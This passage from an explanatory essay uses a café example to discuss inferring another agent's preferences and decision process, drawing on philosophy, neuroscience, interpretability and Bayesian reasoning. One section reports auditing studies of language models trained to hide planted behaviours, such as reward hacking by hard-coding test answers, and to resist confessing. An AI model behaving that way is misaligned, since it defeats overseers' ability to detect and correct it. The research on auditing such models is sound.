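As with the advance orders, Ben should first write down what each account predicts. He should also ask a few people who know only that she buys cake every day to predict her answer. Their predictions let him estimate f, the probability that the folk theory alone would produce her answer.

He then needs similar questions whose answers he can check. Suppose he wants to know whether she notices when having a dish within reach influences her choice. He picks 40 pairs of dishes and has the café put one or the other beside the till on randomly chosen days. He can tell from her purchases, without knowing what she wants, for which pairs position changes what she buys. Later he asks her, pair by pair, whether position made a difference. With a language model, the tester can instead instil random preferences and ask about them in separate conversations.

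Ann's answers need to be more accurate than those of two control groups. If people who have only a list of the dishes do as well, she may be relying on the folk theory. If people who have seen all her purchases do as well, she may be inferring her motives from her own behaviour. For a language model, the first control is an untrained copy, and the second is another model trained on records of the original model's choices.

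To test for grounding, Ben can change how Ann chooses in a way she would not expect, then see whether her account changes too. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which other researchers have found can alter how people weigh attributes. If her account correctly reflects changes that nobody, including her, would have guessed, it probably depends on the process it describes. With a language model, the tester can also compare the parts that drive its choices with those that drive its reports. If Ann's answers pass these tests but become unreliable when she has something to gain from misleading Ben, he should trust them only when she has nothing to gain.

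Finally, he can work out how strongly her answer about cake should count as evidence. Suppose people with only the list expect position to sway Ann in 20 of the 40 pairs, mostly those that include a dessert. Her purchases show that it sways her in ten of these 20. She says that it does in nine of those ten, but also in three of the other ten. So when the folk theory predicts that position will sway her, she is three times as likely to report being swayed if she is as if she isn't. Cake and salad is that kind of pair. If the café won't move its cake cabinet and Ann says that having cake within reach sways her, Ben can triple the odds of his account against a plain liking for cake, from 3.5 to 10.5. If she had said that position swayed her in all 20 pairs, the ratio would have been 1, and her answer about cake would not have changed the odds.

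## Comparing the decision processes directly

Ben can observe Ann's purchases, advance orders and answers, but he wants to know whether the process that produces them resembles his own. He can't look inside her to check. According to an old argument, he doesn't need to, because he can use his own process as an example.

### One's own case as evidence

In the argument from analogy, Ben reasons from his own case to Ann's. He buys cake because he yields to temptation, so when Ann buys cake, he infers that she probably yields too. Critics usually object that this generalises from a single case, since even a thousand observations of Ben yielding are all observations of one person. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares such an observer to someone who draws balls from one urn to find out what is in another.

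Sober thinks the real problem is whether the cases are correlated, not how many there are. A thousand balls from the first urn reveal nothing about the second if the urns' contents are independent, but one ball may reveal a lot if they are correlated. You can sensibly infer from your own navel that other people have navels, but it would be silly to infer from your own purple bow tie that they own one too, though you have one case of each. Ben therefore needs some further fact that connects his case with Ann's. Sober argues that this fact will normally be a common cause, such as common ancestry.

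Suppose two animals behave in the same way, and either of two internal mechanisms, M and A, could produce the behaviour. Their distant ancestors did not behave like this. If both animals have M, it may have evolved only once, in an ancestor they share. If one has M and the other has A, at least two changes must have taken place. Biologists often prefer the history with fewer changes, and Sober shows when probability theory supports them. He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that two lines of descent evolve independently once they separate. It follows that:

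P(self has M | other has M) > P(self has M | other has A)

An observer who has M therefore has some evidence that the other has M too, and this evidence is stronger the more reliably descendants keep their ancestors' traits. Suppose a shared ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, and each descendant has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the ancestor's mechanism and a 10 per cent chance of having the alternative. The two descendants then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This makes an observer 4.6 times as likely to have M if the other has M as if the other has A. If the chance of keeping the mechanism is only 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.08.

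Sober adds that the argument fails if the behaviour arose separately in the two lineages. Some ants make slaves, as some humans have, but they did not inherit the practice from a common ancestor, so human motives are not evidence about the motives of ants.

The other regular at the café, who buys cake because she likes it, is presumably as closely related to Ann as Ben is. Her case is therefore evidence that Ann likes cake, and it is exactly as strong as Ben's evidence that Ann yields, so the two cancel. Ben can use common ancestry to infer what nearly everyone shares, such as getting hungry or finding sugar pleasant, but not to work out which of two common human reasons for buying cake is Ann's.

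### What shared training supports

Ancestry is only one kind of common cause. Sober points out that students of the same teacher also resemble each other, and two AI systems might resemble each other because of shared design and training. Two running copies of one language model are the strongest case. They have the same weights, so they carry out the same computation, although different instructions may lead them to pursue different goals.

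The inference is weaker for models that share only part of their history. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B extra training that instilled one of 14 hidden behaviours in each, such as promoting itself or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. If one of these models used itself as a guide to the others, it would probably be right about most of what they had in common before the extra training, and often wrong about what the training had changed. Even among models with the same hidden behaviour, those that had learned it from documents describing it admitted to it more readily than those that had learned it from sample conversations.

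A shared architecture without shared training is weaker evidence that two networks decide alike. An architecture limits what a network can compute, for example by fixing how many sequential steps it can take before it answers, so two networks with the same architecture are likely to share those limits. Whether they also share a planner depends on what they learned. Testers can rerun the history, which biologists usually cannot, by training many networks with the same architecture from different random starting points. They can then count how often a mechanism found in one network also appears in another, which gives an estimate of the correlation that Sober's argument needs.

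Sober doubted that the argument extends from people to computers. He wrote that people build computers to produce certain behaviour, which arguably gives no reason to expect the mechanisms behind it to resemble human ones. A modern language model has a closer connection with people because it learns from their writing, but it does not learn from the processes that produced that writing. If people who yield to temptation and people who simply like cake wrote exactly the same things, training on either group's writing would produce the same model, so the model's mechanism would be no evidence of theirs. In reality the two groups probably write different things, and a model may learn to reproduce the difference. It could still learn to write convincingly about regretting a cake without having any process that resembles temptation.

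### Altering the same part in both agents

Suppose that Ben and Ann are robots whose networks a tester can inspect and alter. The tester looks in each network for activity that may represent value, because it rises and falls with how strongly the robot favours a dish across different menus and prices. The tester also looks for activity that may be involved in planning, such as activity that represents what the robot will do several steps later. Activity can accompany a choice without influencing it, so the tester then alters each kind of activity and checks whether the same alteration has the same effect in both robots.

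With Ben's usual numbers (0.5 for salad, 0 for cake and 1 for temptation), he switches to salad if the tester raises its value by 0.6. He also switches if the tester leaves the values alone but blocks the signal that the cake is within reach. If Ann likes cake and chooses well, blocking that signal doesn't change her choice.

The tester can go further and write Ben's values into both robots. Ann then has a known reward, at least during the test, so the tester no longer has to guess what she originally wanted. The same amount of activity may mean different things in different networks, so the units need calibrating. The tester could do this with dishes that tempt neither robot, for example by finding how large an alteration offsets a given payment in each.

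All of this depends on having found the right parts. A common framework for checking this is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its general theory. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be carrying out and specify which activity in the network corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual test, an interchange intervention, in which researchers take the activity that the network produced for one input and swap it in while the network is processing another.

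*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A researcher suspects that the network first decides whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two verdicts. The table shows what this algorithm does with two inputs, and what it does with the first input when the left-hand verdict is replaced with the one from the second.

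| Input | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A and B C | yes | no | no |
| D E and F F | no | yes | no |
| A A and B C, with the left verdict from D E | no | no | yes |

The researcher now picks the activity thought to represent the left-hand verdict and makes the same swap in the network. If the guess is correct, the network will output "yes", although it output "no" for both original inputs. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and calculates the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this proportion, called interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

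For the two robots, the algorithm would have a variable for the value of each dish, another for whether a dish is within reach, and a final comparison. The tester would run each robot once with the cake on the counter and once with it in the kitchen, then replace the "within reach" activity in the first run with that from the second. If an algorithm with the same settings passes such tests in both Ben and Ann, the tester has evidence that they share a planner.

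### Shared and separate signals in brains

No tester can make this comparison precisely with a living person, but neuroscientists have looked for the parts it would need. In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) scanned 36 people during two tasks. In one, participants repeatedly chose between two images. They could see how much each image might pay, but had to learn from experience which was more likely to pay. In the other, they watched another player make such choices and earned money by predicting them. The player was a computer program, though participants believed it was an earlier participant.

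The researchers looked for brain activity that varied with reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards people expected and those they received. When people chose for themselves, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, varied with their own errors. When they predicted the other player's choices, activity in the same region varied with the errors that player would have made. This fits the theory that people use their own valuation process to model other people's valuations. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* cites a meta-analysis that also found this region signalling reward errors, whether the reward went to the person in the scanner or to someone else. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* adds some causal evidence from a study of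 patients with injuries to the region.

However, people did more than use their own decision process to simulate the other player. The model that best explained their predictions also learned from a second error, the difference between the choice they expected the player to make and the one it made. Activity in other parts of the frontal lobes varied with this second error. People also adjusted for the player's attitude to risk. In their own choices, 23 of the 36 avoided risk, but only three did so when predicting the player, which was indifferent to risk. In a separate experiment with a player that avoided risk, people's predictions changed to match. Hiroyuki Nakahara, one of the researchers, suggests in an account published by the research institute RIKEN that the second signal may become especially important when the other person has different values.

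The results describe how an observer models another player. They are not evidence that the other player decides in the same way, and here the other player was a program with no brain. They do support a more general similarity between people, since activity in the region followed the participants' own reward errors across the whole group. If Ann's brain is typical, Ben can expect a value signal in roughly the same place in both their brains, but he can't assume it affects their choices in the same way.

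A brain scan also averages over many cells, so one active region could contain separate cells for oneself and for others. Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* by recording from single cells. Two monkeys sat facing each other and took turns choosing between pictures that differed in how often they brought a reward. The researchers recorded from 205 neurons in the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe.

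Of these neurons, 127 signalled the value of pictures, and they encoded it in much the same way whether the monkey had learned the value from its own choices or by watching its partner's. A program trained to read values from the neurons while the partner was choosing could also read the monkey's own values later. Mostly different neurons signalled the partner's choices and the monkey's own. Thirty-one signalled the partner's coming choice, 37 signalled the monkey's own, and nine signalled both.

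The two sets of choice neurons seemed to work in similar ways. In both, the values of the competing pictures had opposite effects on activity, easier decisions produced stronger signals, and some neurons switched from signalling value to signalling the choice. Grabenhorst and colleagues reproduced these features in a simulated circuit in which shared value neurons feed two separate decision systems, one for the monkey's own choices and one for its partner's. A brain that worked like this would have a built-in self-derived prior, because it would work out the partner's choices with a copy of the process it uses for its own.

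To test whether that prior was true, researchers would also have to record the partner's neurons while it made its own choices. Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded from one monkey of the pair at a time, so they could compare that monkey's decisions with its model of its partner, but not with the partner's own decision process. How much is shared may also vary between brain regions. Jin and colleagues (2022) found that one region in people signalled prediction errors for both their own outcomes and those they observed, but that activity patterns in three others distinguished people's own choices and outcomes from someone else's.

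### A plan inside a game-playing network

Researchers can alter an artificial network much more precisely than a brain. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so players need to think ahead. Nobody had given the network an explicit model of the puzzle or a procedure for planning, and its skill could have come from learned rules of thumb.

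Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that planned would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to predict these directions from the network's activity. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the layout of the board.

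The probes also let the researchers watch plans develop. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans matched its later moves more closely.

They then tested whether the plans influenced what the network did. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take either a short or a long route, and 200 more in which a box could. Without intervention, the network used the short route. The researchers then added to the network's activity the patterns that the probes had learned, to make it represent avoiding the short route and starting on the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the network solved the level by the player's long route 90 to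 99 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random patterns of similar strength. For the box's long route, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent.

This gives a tester a good candidate for planning. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design, so a tester could compare the two networks by making equivalent alterations in both and checking whether they change route equally often. The experiments do not identify a candidate for value, because they show that the network represents a route and follows it, but not which activity, if any, makes it prefer boxes on targets or short routes to long ones.

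The network's method also differed from the planning algorithms common in reinforcement learning, which tend to search only forwards from the current position. An observer that planned this way and assumed the network did the same would have been right that the network planned but wrong about how.

### Looking for goals that somebody planted

If researchers can read goals from a network, they should be able to find one somebody deliberately put there. Sheshadri and colleagues describe such a test from 2025, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the people who set the score did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

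Because one model is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained these models not to admit to their hidden behaviours, then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate them. Haiku questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Using only ordinary conversation, Haiku succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

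Examining the target model's internal activity helped less than varying its prompts. The investigator succeeded most often, in 58.0 per cent of runs, with a tool that used an auxiliary model to write many different text openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confessing.

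Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The investigator used a tool that separates a network's activity into recognisable features and saw features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but still failed to identify the cheating. Interventions could also create false evidence. When the researchers pushed the models' activity in a direction associated with honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

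Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may make better use of such tools. They also warn that their models may be easier to interpret than models whose goals emerge during broader training, because narrow extra training changes only a small, recognisable part of a network.

Even an investigator that found every planted behaviour would not answer Ben's question. A report that a model flatters its users describes the model's policy, but the model might want to please them or might follow a rule that it would keep to whatever it wanted. To check whether anyone can tell the difference, a tester should plant the reward and the planner separately. One robot could prefer salad but yield to temptation, and another could simply like cake, with both trained to behave identically at the counter. Investigators would then have to identify which was which from the networks alone. If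 they could not do this for robots whose preferences the tester already knew, Ben would have little reason to trust their opinion of Ann.

### Many explanations of one network

An explanation that passes every test may be only one of many that would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either.

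Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task by themselves. They found 85, and the activity of each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in 536 ways on average. They then took two algorithms for the task and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used.

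The number of explanations grew with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was 38, and with five it was 910,000. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, which offers some hope for networks that do many different things. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account of a network because it involves one more neuron.

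Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. If a researcher may use any mapping between a network and an algorithm, however complicated, then any algorithm that solves the same task as the network counts as an abstraction of it, meaning that it passes every interchange intervention. The proof requires further conditions, such as each layer of the network preserving all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do with it, and select activity that makes the network give the required answer. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as the planner accounts for all the behaviour in the proof that any want fits any behaviour.

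Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With complicated mappings, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models that still had random weights and could not do the task. When they allowed only linear mappings, which roughly amount to rotating the activity, they came close to a perfect match only when the models were fully trained.

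Restricting the mapping therefore makes the test meaningful again, but the restriction needs justification. Linear mappings are appropriate if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes do not. They say that nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

A tester can still take precautions. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping fitted to some inputs will work on new ones, so the tester should check the mapping on inputs not used to fit it. The tester should also try to match Ben's decision process to an untrained copy of Ann's network. If it fits the untrained copy as well as it fits Ann's network, the fit is no evidence about Ann. The tester should also use the same kind of mapping for both agents, because a more flexible one for Ann would make her look more like Ben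 than she is.

### Which part is the preference

Suppose these precautions leave a single algorithm for Ann, which assigns a number to each dish and picks the dish with the highest number. The tester still has to decide whether the numbers measure how much she wants each dish or how much she wants to avoid it. Raising the number for salad makes her buy salad under either interpretation, so no change to the network can show which is right, and the tester needs a further premise.

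One reply is to add requirements like Armstrong's structural assumptions, which shrink the set of possible labellings. Suppose Ann's algorithm has three modules, two of which feed into the third. The labels "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" can be assigned to them in six ways. If the action selector has to be the module that receives input from the other two, only two ways remain. If preferences also have to change more slowly than beliefs, the tester can decide between those two by measuring how much each module changes after a new observation. A further requirement, for example that agents generally seek more of what they prefer, could exclude the reading on which Ann avoids what she wants.

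Testers can try such requirements on programs whose authors know which part holds the reward. If a set of requirements picks out the right part in a wide range of programs, testers have some reason to use it on other agents. Behaviour alone could never provide this kind of empirical check, although the check depends on the authors' view of what counts as a reward.

The requirements can also settle in advance the question Ben wants to answer. Suppose that Ann's urge for cake appears when she sees one and disappears a few minutes after she leaves the café. If preferences have to change slowly, this urge is not a preference. The tester will assign it to her planner as a temptation and conclude that Ben was right. A critic who thinks Ann really does want cake at the counter would reject the requirement. The critic could point out that hunger comes and goes just as quickly, yet most people would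 say a hungry person wants food. Ben and the critic would agree about every part of Ann's mechanism and still disagree about her planner.

### When the mechanisms differ

The tester may instead find that Ann's mechanism clearly differs from Ben's. They could still have the same planner, because different mechanisms can compute the same function, as the two methods for "exclusive or" do.

Sober considers how such a discovery affects the argument from ancestry. Suppose Ben yields to temptation because of one type of brain state, and Ann's brain is in a different state when she buys cake. Her state may be another physical form of yielding to temptation, or just a liking for cake. Both possibilities require the same number of evolutionary changes, so ancestry no longer favours either. The discovery removes one of Ben's reasons for thinking Ann is like him, without giving him a reason to think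 she isn't.

To refute the claim, the tester has to find a reward function that leads the two mechanisms to different policies. Knowing how the mechanisms work makes it easier to find one. A robot that searches only forwards and one that also searches backwards from its goal may choose the same route when they have plenty of time. If the tester cuts their searches short, they will have examined different routes and may set off in different directions. Two planners that disagree only under time pressure may be similar enough for predicting unhurried decisions but not rushed ones.

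Two agents can also have the same parts, connected in the same way, and still have different planners because the settings differ. If temptation adds 0.2 to the value of a cake within reach in Ann's mechanism and 1 in Ben's, someone who values salad at 0.5 and cake at 0 will buy the salad with Ann's planner but the cake with Ben's. A diagram of the parts would look the same for both, so the tester would notice the difference only by giving both mechanisms the same values and comparing their choices.

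## Combining the results into a verdict

Ben now has several kinds of evidence about Ann, and none of them settles the question alone. To weigh them together, he lists the rival accounts, sets their starting odds and works out a likelihood ratio for each result. He then reduces each ratio to allow for doubt about its linking assumption, and checks whether the results depend on one another.

In the example below, the probabilities are invented and Ann is a robot whose network a tester can alter. The two accounts to compare are that she wants salad but yields to temptation, like Ben, and that she wants cake and chooses well, like the other regular.

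### Starting odds and likelihood ratios

Before any tests, Ben thought his own account was 3.5 times as likely as the other, and the other regular held the opposite odds. Each had derived these odds from their own case, and Ben wants to test them, so the calculation starts at even odds to avoid favouring either. Each result then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Result | Probability if she yields | Probability if she wants cake | Ratio | Odds that she yields |
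|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 |
| She buys cake every day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| She says that she gives in to temptation | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 1 |
| She switches to salad when the tester blocks the signal that cake is within reach | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 15 to 1 |

Odds of 15 to 1 correspond to a probability of 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

Ben should also work out what the opposite results would have done. If Ann had denied feeling tempted, the ratio would have been 0.25/0.70, or 0.36. If she had gone on buying cake after the tester blocked the signal, it would have been 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Together, these results would have lowered the probability of Ben's account to about 14 per cent. Under each account, the probabilities of a result and its opposite add up to 1, so a result can favour Ben's account only if its opposite would have counted against it. If Ben would have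 explained a denial as embarrassment, he expects a tempted Ann to deny it sometimes, and the 0.75 he gave to her admitting it may be too high.

A result can also be unlikely under the rival account without supporting Ben's. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) made this point about the trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died. A medical expert had put the frequency of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. But two murders are also very unlikely, and the Society said the jury needed to compare how likely the deaths were under each explanation.

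### Doubt about a linking assumption

The internal test relies on the tester having found the right signal. Suppose the probability of this is 0.7. If the tester blocked some other activity by mistake, let Ann switch to salad with probability 0.35 whichever account is true. Her switch then has these probabilities:

If she yields: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.525

If she wants cake: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.175

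The ratio falls from 6 to 3, so the final odds fall from 15:1 to 7.5:1, a probability of about 88 per cent.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model scientific instruments in much the same way. Their instrument either gives the correct reading or gives a positive reading with a fixed probability whatever the truth is, and the scientist does not know which kind it is. This doubt limits what a single reading can show. Even if blocking the right signal always made a tempted Ann switch and never affected an Ann who likes cake, the ratio would be only 0.805/0.105, or 7.7, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the tester blocked the wrong signal.

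Ben can therefore gain more by checking the linking assumption than by making the test more precise. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists trying a dating technique on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. The procedure can likewise be tried on robots whose rewards and planners are known. Suppose two of the robots yield to temptation and two like cake, and only the first two switch to salad. These results are 5.6 times as probable if the procedure finds the right signal as if it doesn't. Confidence in the procedure rises from 70 to 93 per cent, and the ratio for Ann's switch rises from 3 to 4.9, provided that a procedure that works on those robots also works on her.

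Linking assumptions need evidence of their own because an observer who could choose them freely could make the same result support either account. When two hypotheses rely on different assumptions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* compares each hypothesis together with its assumption. Ben, for example, assumed that moving the cakes out of sight removed a temptation, while the other regular assumed that it changed Ann's wants. If both combinations predict equally well that Ann will switch to salad, her switch does not change the odds between them, which depend on how plausible each assumption was beforehand. If Ben's assumption had a probability of 0.8 on his account and the other regular's had 0.2 on hers, his combination is ahead by 4 to 1 both before and after Ann's switch.

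Doubt about the starting odds is easier to handle, because Ben can repeat the calculation with different odds. If he goes back to his original 3.5 to 1, the discounted results bring him to 26 to 1, or 96 per cent. The other regular, who started at 3.5 to 1 against Ben's account, ends at 2.1 to 1 in favour, or 68 per cent. The two still differ in confidence, but both now think that Ann probably yields to temptation, which her purchases could never have led them to agree on.

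### Tests that can fail together

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent under each account, meaning that once Ben supposes an account is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary murder. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60 per cent have blond hair and 60 per cent have type A blood. Among the other suspects, both figures are 40 per cent. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each clue favours La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, so multiplying gives 2.25 to 1. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so together the clues favour the others by 2 to 1.

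The detective can still multiply if the second ratio takes account of the first clue. Among blond suspects, a third of those from La Jolla and all of the others have type A blood. The second ratio is therefore 1/3, and 1.5 × 1/3 gives the correct figure of 0.5. The expert in the Clark trial made no such adjustment when he squared the frequency of a single cot death to get 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

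Results can also depend on one another because they share a doubtful assumption. Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it through light and electron microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. But the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing samples, and most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were not real parts of the cell. In other cases the conclusion is right even though the evidence is less varied than it looks. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that transformed one type of bacterium into another. All six came from samples purified in the same way. Critics said these samples could contain traces of protein, but biologists now accept that the substance was DNA.

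Suppose the tester repeats the blocking test on Ann with a different cake each time, using the same identification of the signal throughout, and Ann switches to salad every time. The table shows the combined ratio in favour of Ben's account under three ways of treating the repeated results.

| Number of tests | Multiplied as if independent | One shared assumption, and random results if it is false | One shared assumption, and identical results if it is false |
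|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

The last column applies if blocking the wrong activity has the same effect every time, with a 35 per cent chance that the effect is a switch to salad. In that case, three agreeing tests support Ben's account less than one does. If the tester had found the right signal, a tempted Ann would switch only 60 per cent of the time, so her switching in all three tests suggests that something else is causing it.

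Similarly, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive reading from the same instrument, about a different prediction of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens most readily when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable one often gives positive readings, and the predictions are weak. Their unreliable instrument gives random readings, as in the table's middle column. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, considers this a limitation and instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. A wrongly identified signal could easily produce such a bias.

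Ann's report and the internal test could share an assumption too. Suppose the tester identified the temptation signal by looking for activity that accompanies her reports of temptation. If she misdescribes her motives, the tester may have found the wrong signal, and one mistake could produce both results. Ben should not multiply 2.5 by 3 unless the tester identified the signal in some other way. Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does little harm if it is almost certainly true. Ben can therefore concentrate on the ones people have reason to dispute.

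### Rivals that fit every result

A critic can always construct an account that makes every result so far certain. Here, the critic might say that Ann wants cake, and that quirks of her planner make her report temptation and switch to salad when the tester blocks the signal. The two results had a joint probability of 0.75 × 0.525, or 0.39, on Ben's account and 1 on the critic's, so they favour the critic's account by 2.5 to 1. Such an account always has a ratio of at least 1 against any other, so only low starting odds can keep its final odds low, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of such theories in general. If the critic's account began at 1 to 1,000 against Ben's, it is now at about 1 to 390.

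Low starting odds are reasonable here because the critic could have invented quirks to fit any of the four possible combinations of results. Ben has to divide the probability he gives to such quirks among all four.

This argument does not apply to the negated version of Ben's account, which reverses both Ann's wants and her planner. The ratio between the two versions stays at exactly 1 whatever the results. Ben can give the negated version low starting odds only by making a normative assumption, for example that agents generally act to get what they want. He should state that assumption alongside his verdict.

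The figure of 88 per cent also leaves out accounts that nobody has thought of. Suppose Ben had reserved 20 per cent for these at the start and divided the rest equally between the two accounts on his list. If the unknown accounts make the results impossible, the probability of his account is still 88 per cent. If they make the results certain, it is 42 per cent. He cannot calculate where the true figure lies between these limits, because an account that nobody has formulated makes no definite predictions. He can conclude only that the probability is at most 88 per cent, if the other figures are right.

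### Acting while the doubt remains

Ben may have to act before he can resolve these doubts. Suppose he is collecting Ann's lunch. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for such cases. They call the rewards that are still compatible with the evidence the feasible set, F. For each possible choice x and each reward function R in F, they calculate the loss L(R, x), which measures how badly the choice would turn out if R were the true reward. The rule is to pick the choice whose worst loss is smallest:

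choose x to minimise: max over R in F of L(R, x)

Suppose that if Ann wants salad, salad is worth 0.5 to her, cake is worth 0, and salad with a small slice of cake is worth 0.4. If she wants cake, salad is worth 0, cake is worth 1, and the combination is worth 0.6. The loss is the value of the best available lunch minus the value of the one Ben brings.

| Ben brings | Loss if she wants salad | Loss if she wants cake | Worst loss | Average loss at 88 per cent |
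|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Salad with a small slice of cake | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

The rule selects the combination, even though it is not the best lunch under either account. If Ben minimised the average loss instead, he would bring plain salad only if he gave his own account a probability above about 86 per cent. Since 88 per cent is only an upper limit, he has good reason to bring the combination.

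Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the rule with a simulated agent that travels along a road and values the balls, squares and triangles it passes. The task is to estimate how strongly the agent prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the compatible rewards allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true answer is 0.39. The rule picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking a compatible reward arbitrarily could give an error as large as 1.64.

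The smallest achievable worst loss also measures how much the remaining doubt matters for a particular decision. It is 0.4 for Ann's lunch and would be zero if Ben knew which account was true. When this figure is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

The rule depends heavily on which rewards Ben counts as compatible. Ann's behaviour alone excludes none of them. If he keeps them all, every lunch he could bring is a terrible choice under some reward. He therefore has to leave out accounts he considers too improbable, and he should leave out fewer when a mistake would be serious.

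Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow the set of possible rewards without fully specifying a planner. They assume only a limit on how much reward each agent loses through imperfect choices, then keep the rewards consistent with every observed agent's limit. In one experiment, agents moved around a grid with 20 portals, and each agent knew how to use only one. As the number of agents rose from one to 20, the best policy's average loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes noisy choices, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

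Their method assumes that all the agents share a reward function, so Ben could not combine Ann's purchases with those of customers who want other things. Setting the limits also partly assumes a planner. On Ben's account, Ann is 0.5 worse off for buying cake. If he set the limit at 0.2 on the same scale, he would exclude his own account before testing it. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the inferred reward performs.

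### When to abandon the prior

A high final probability does not guarantee that the validation has succeeded. Ben should look for these signs of failure:

- He predicts agents with known rewards well but infers the wrong rewards, or an observer who assumes a different planner infers them just as well.
- Ann's reports are no more accurate than the guesses of people who know only the folk theory.
- The algorithm that matches his network to Ann's also matches an untrained copy of hers.
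- The other regular could use the same results to validate her own prior.
- The verdict changes sides if he drops one disputed linking assumption.
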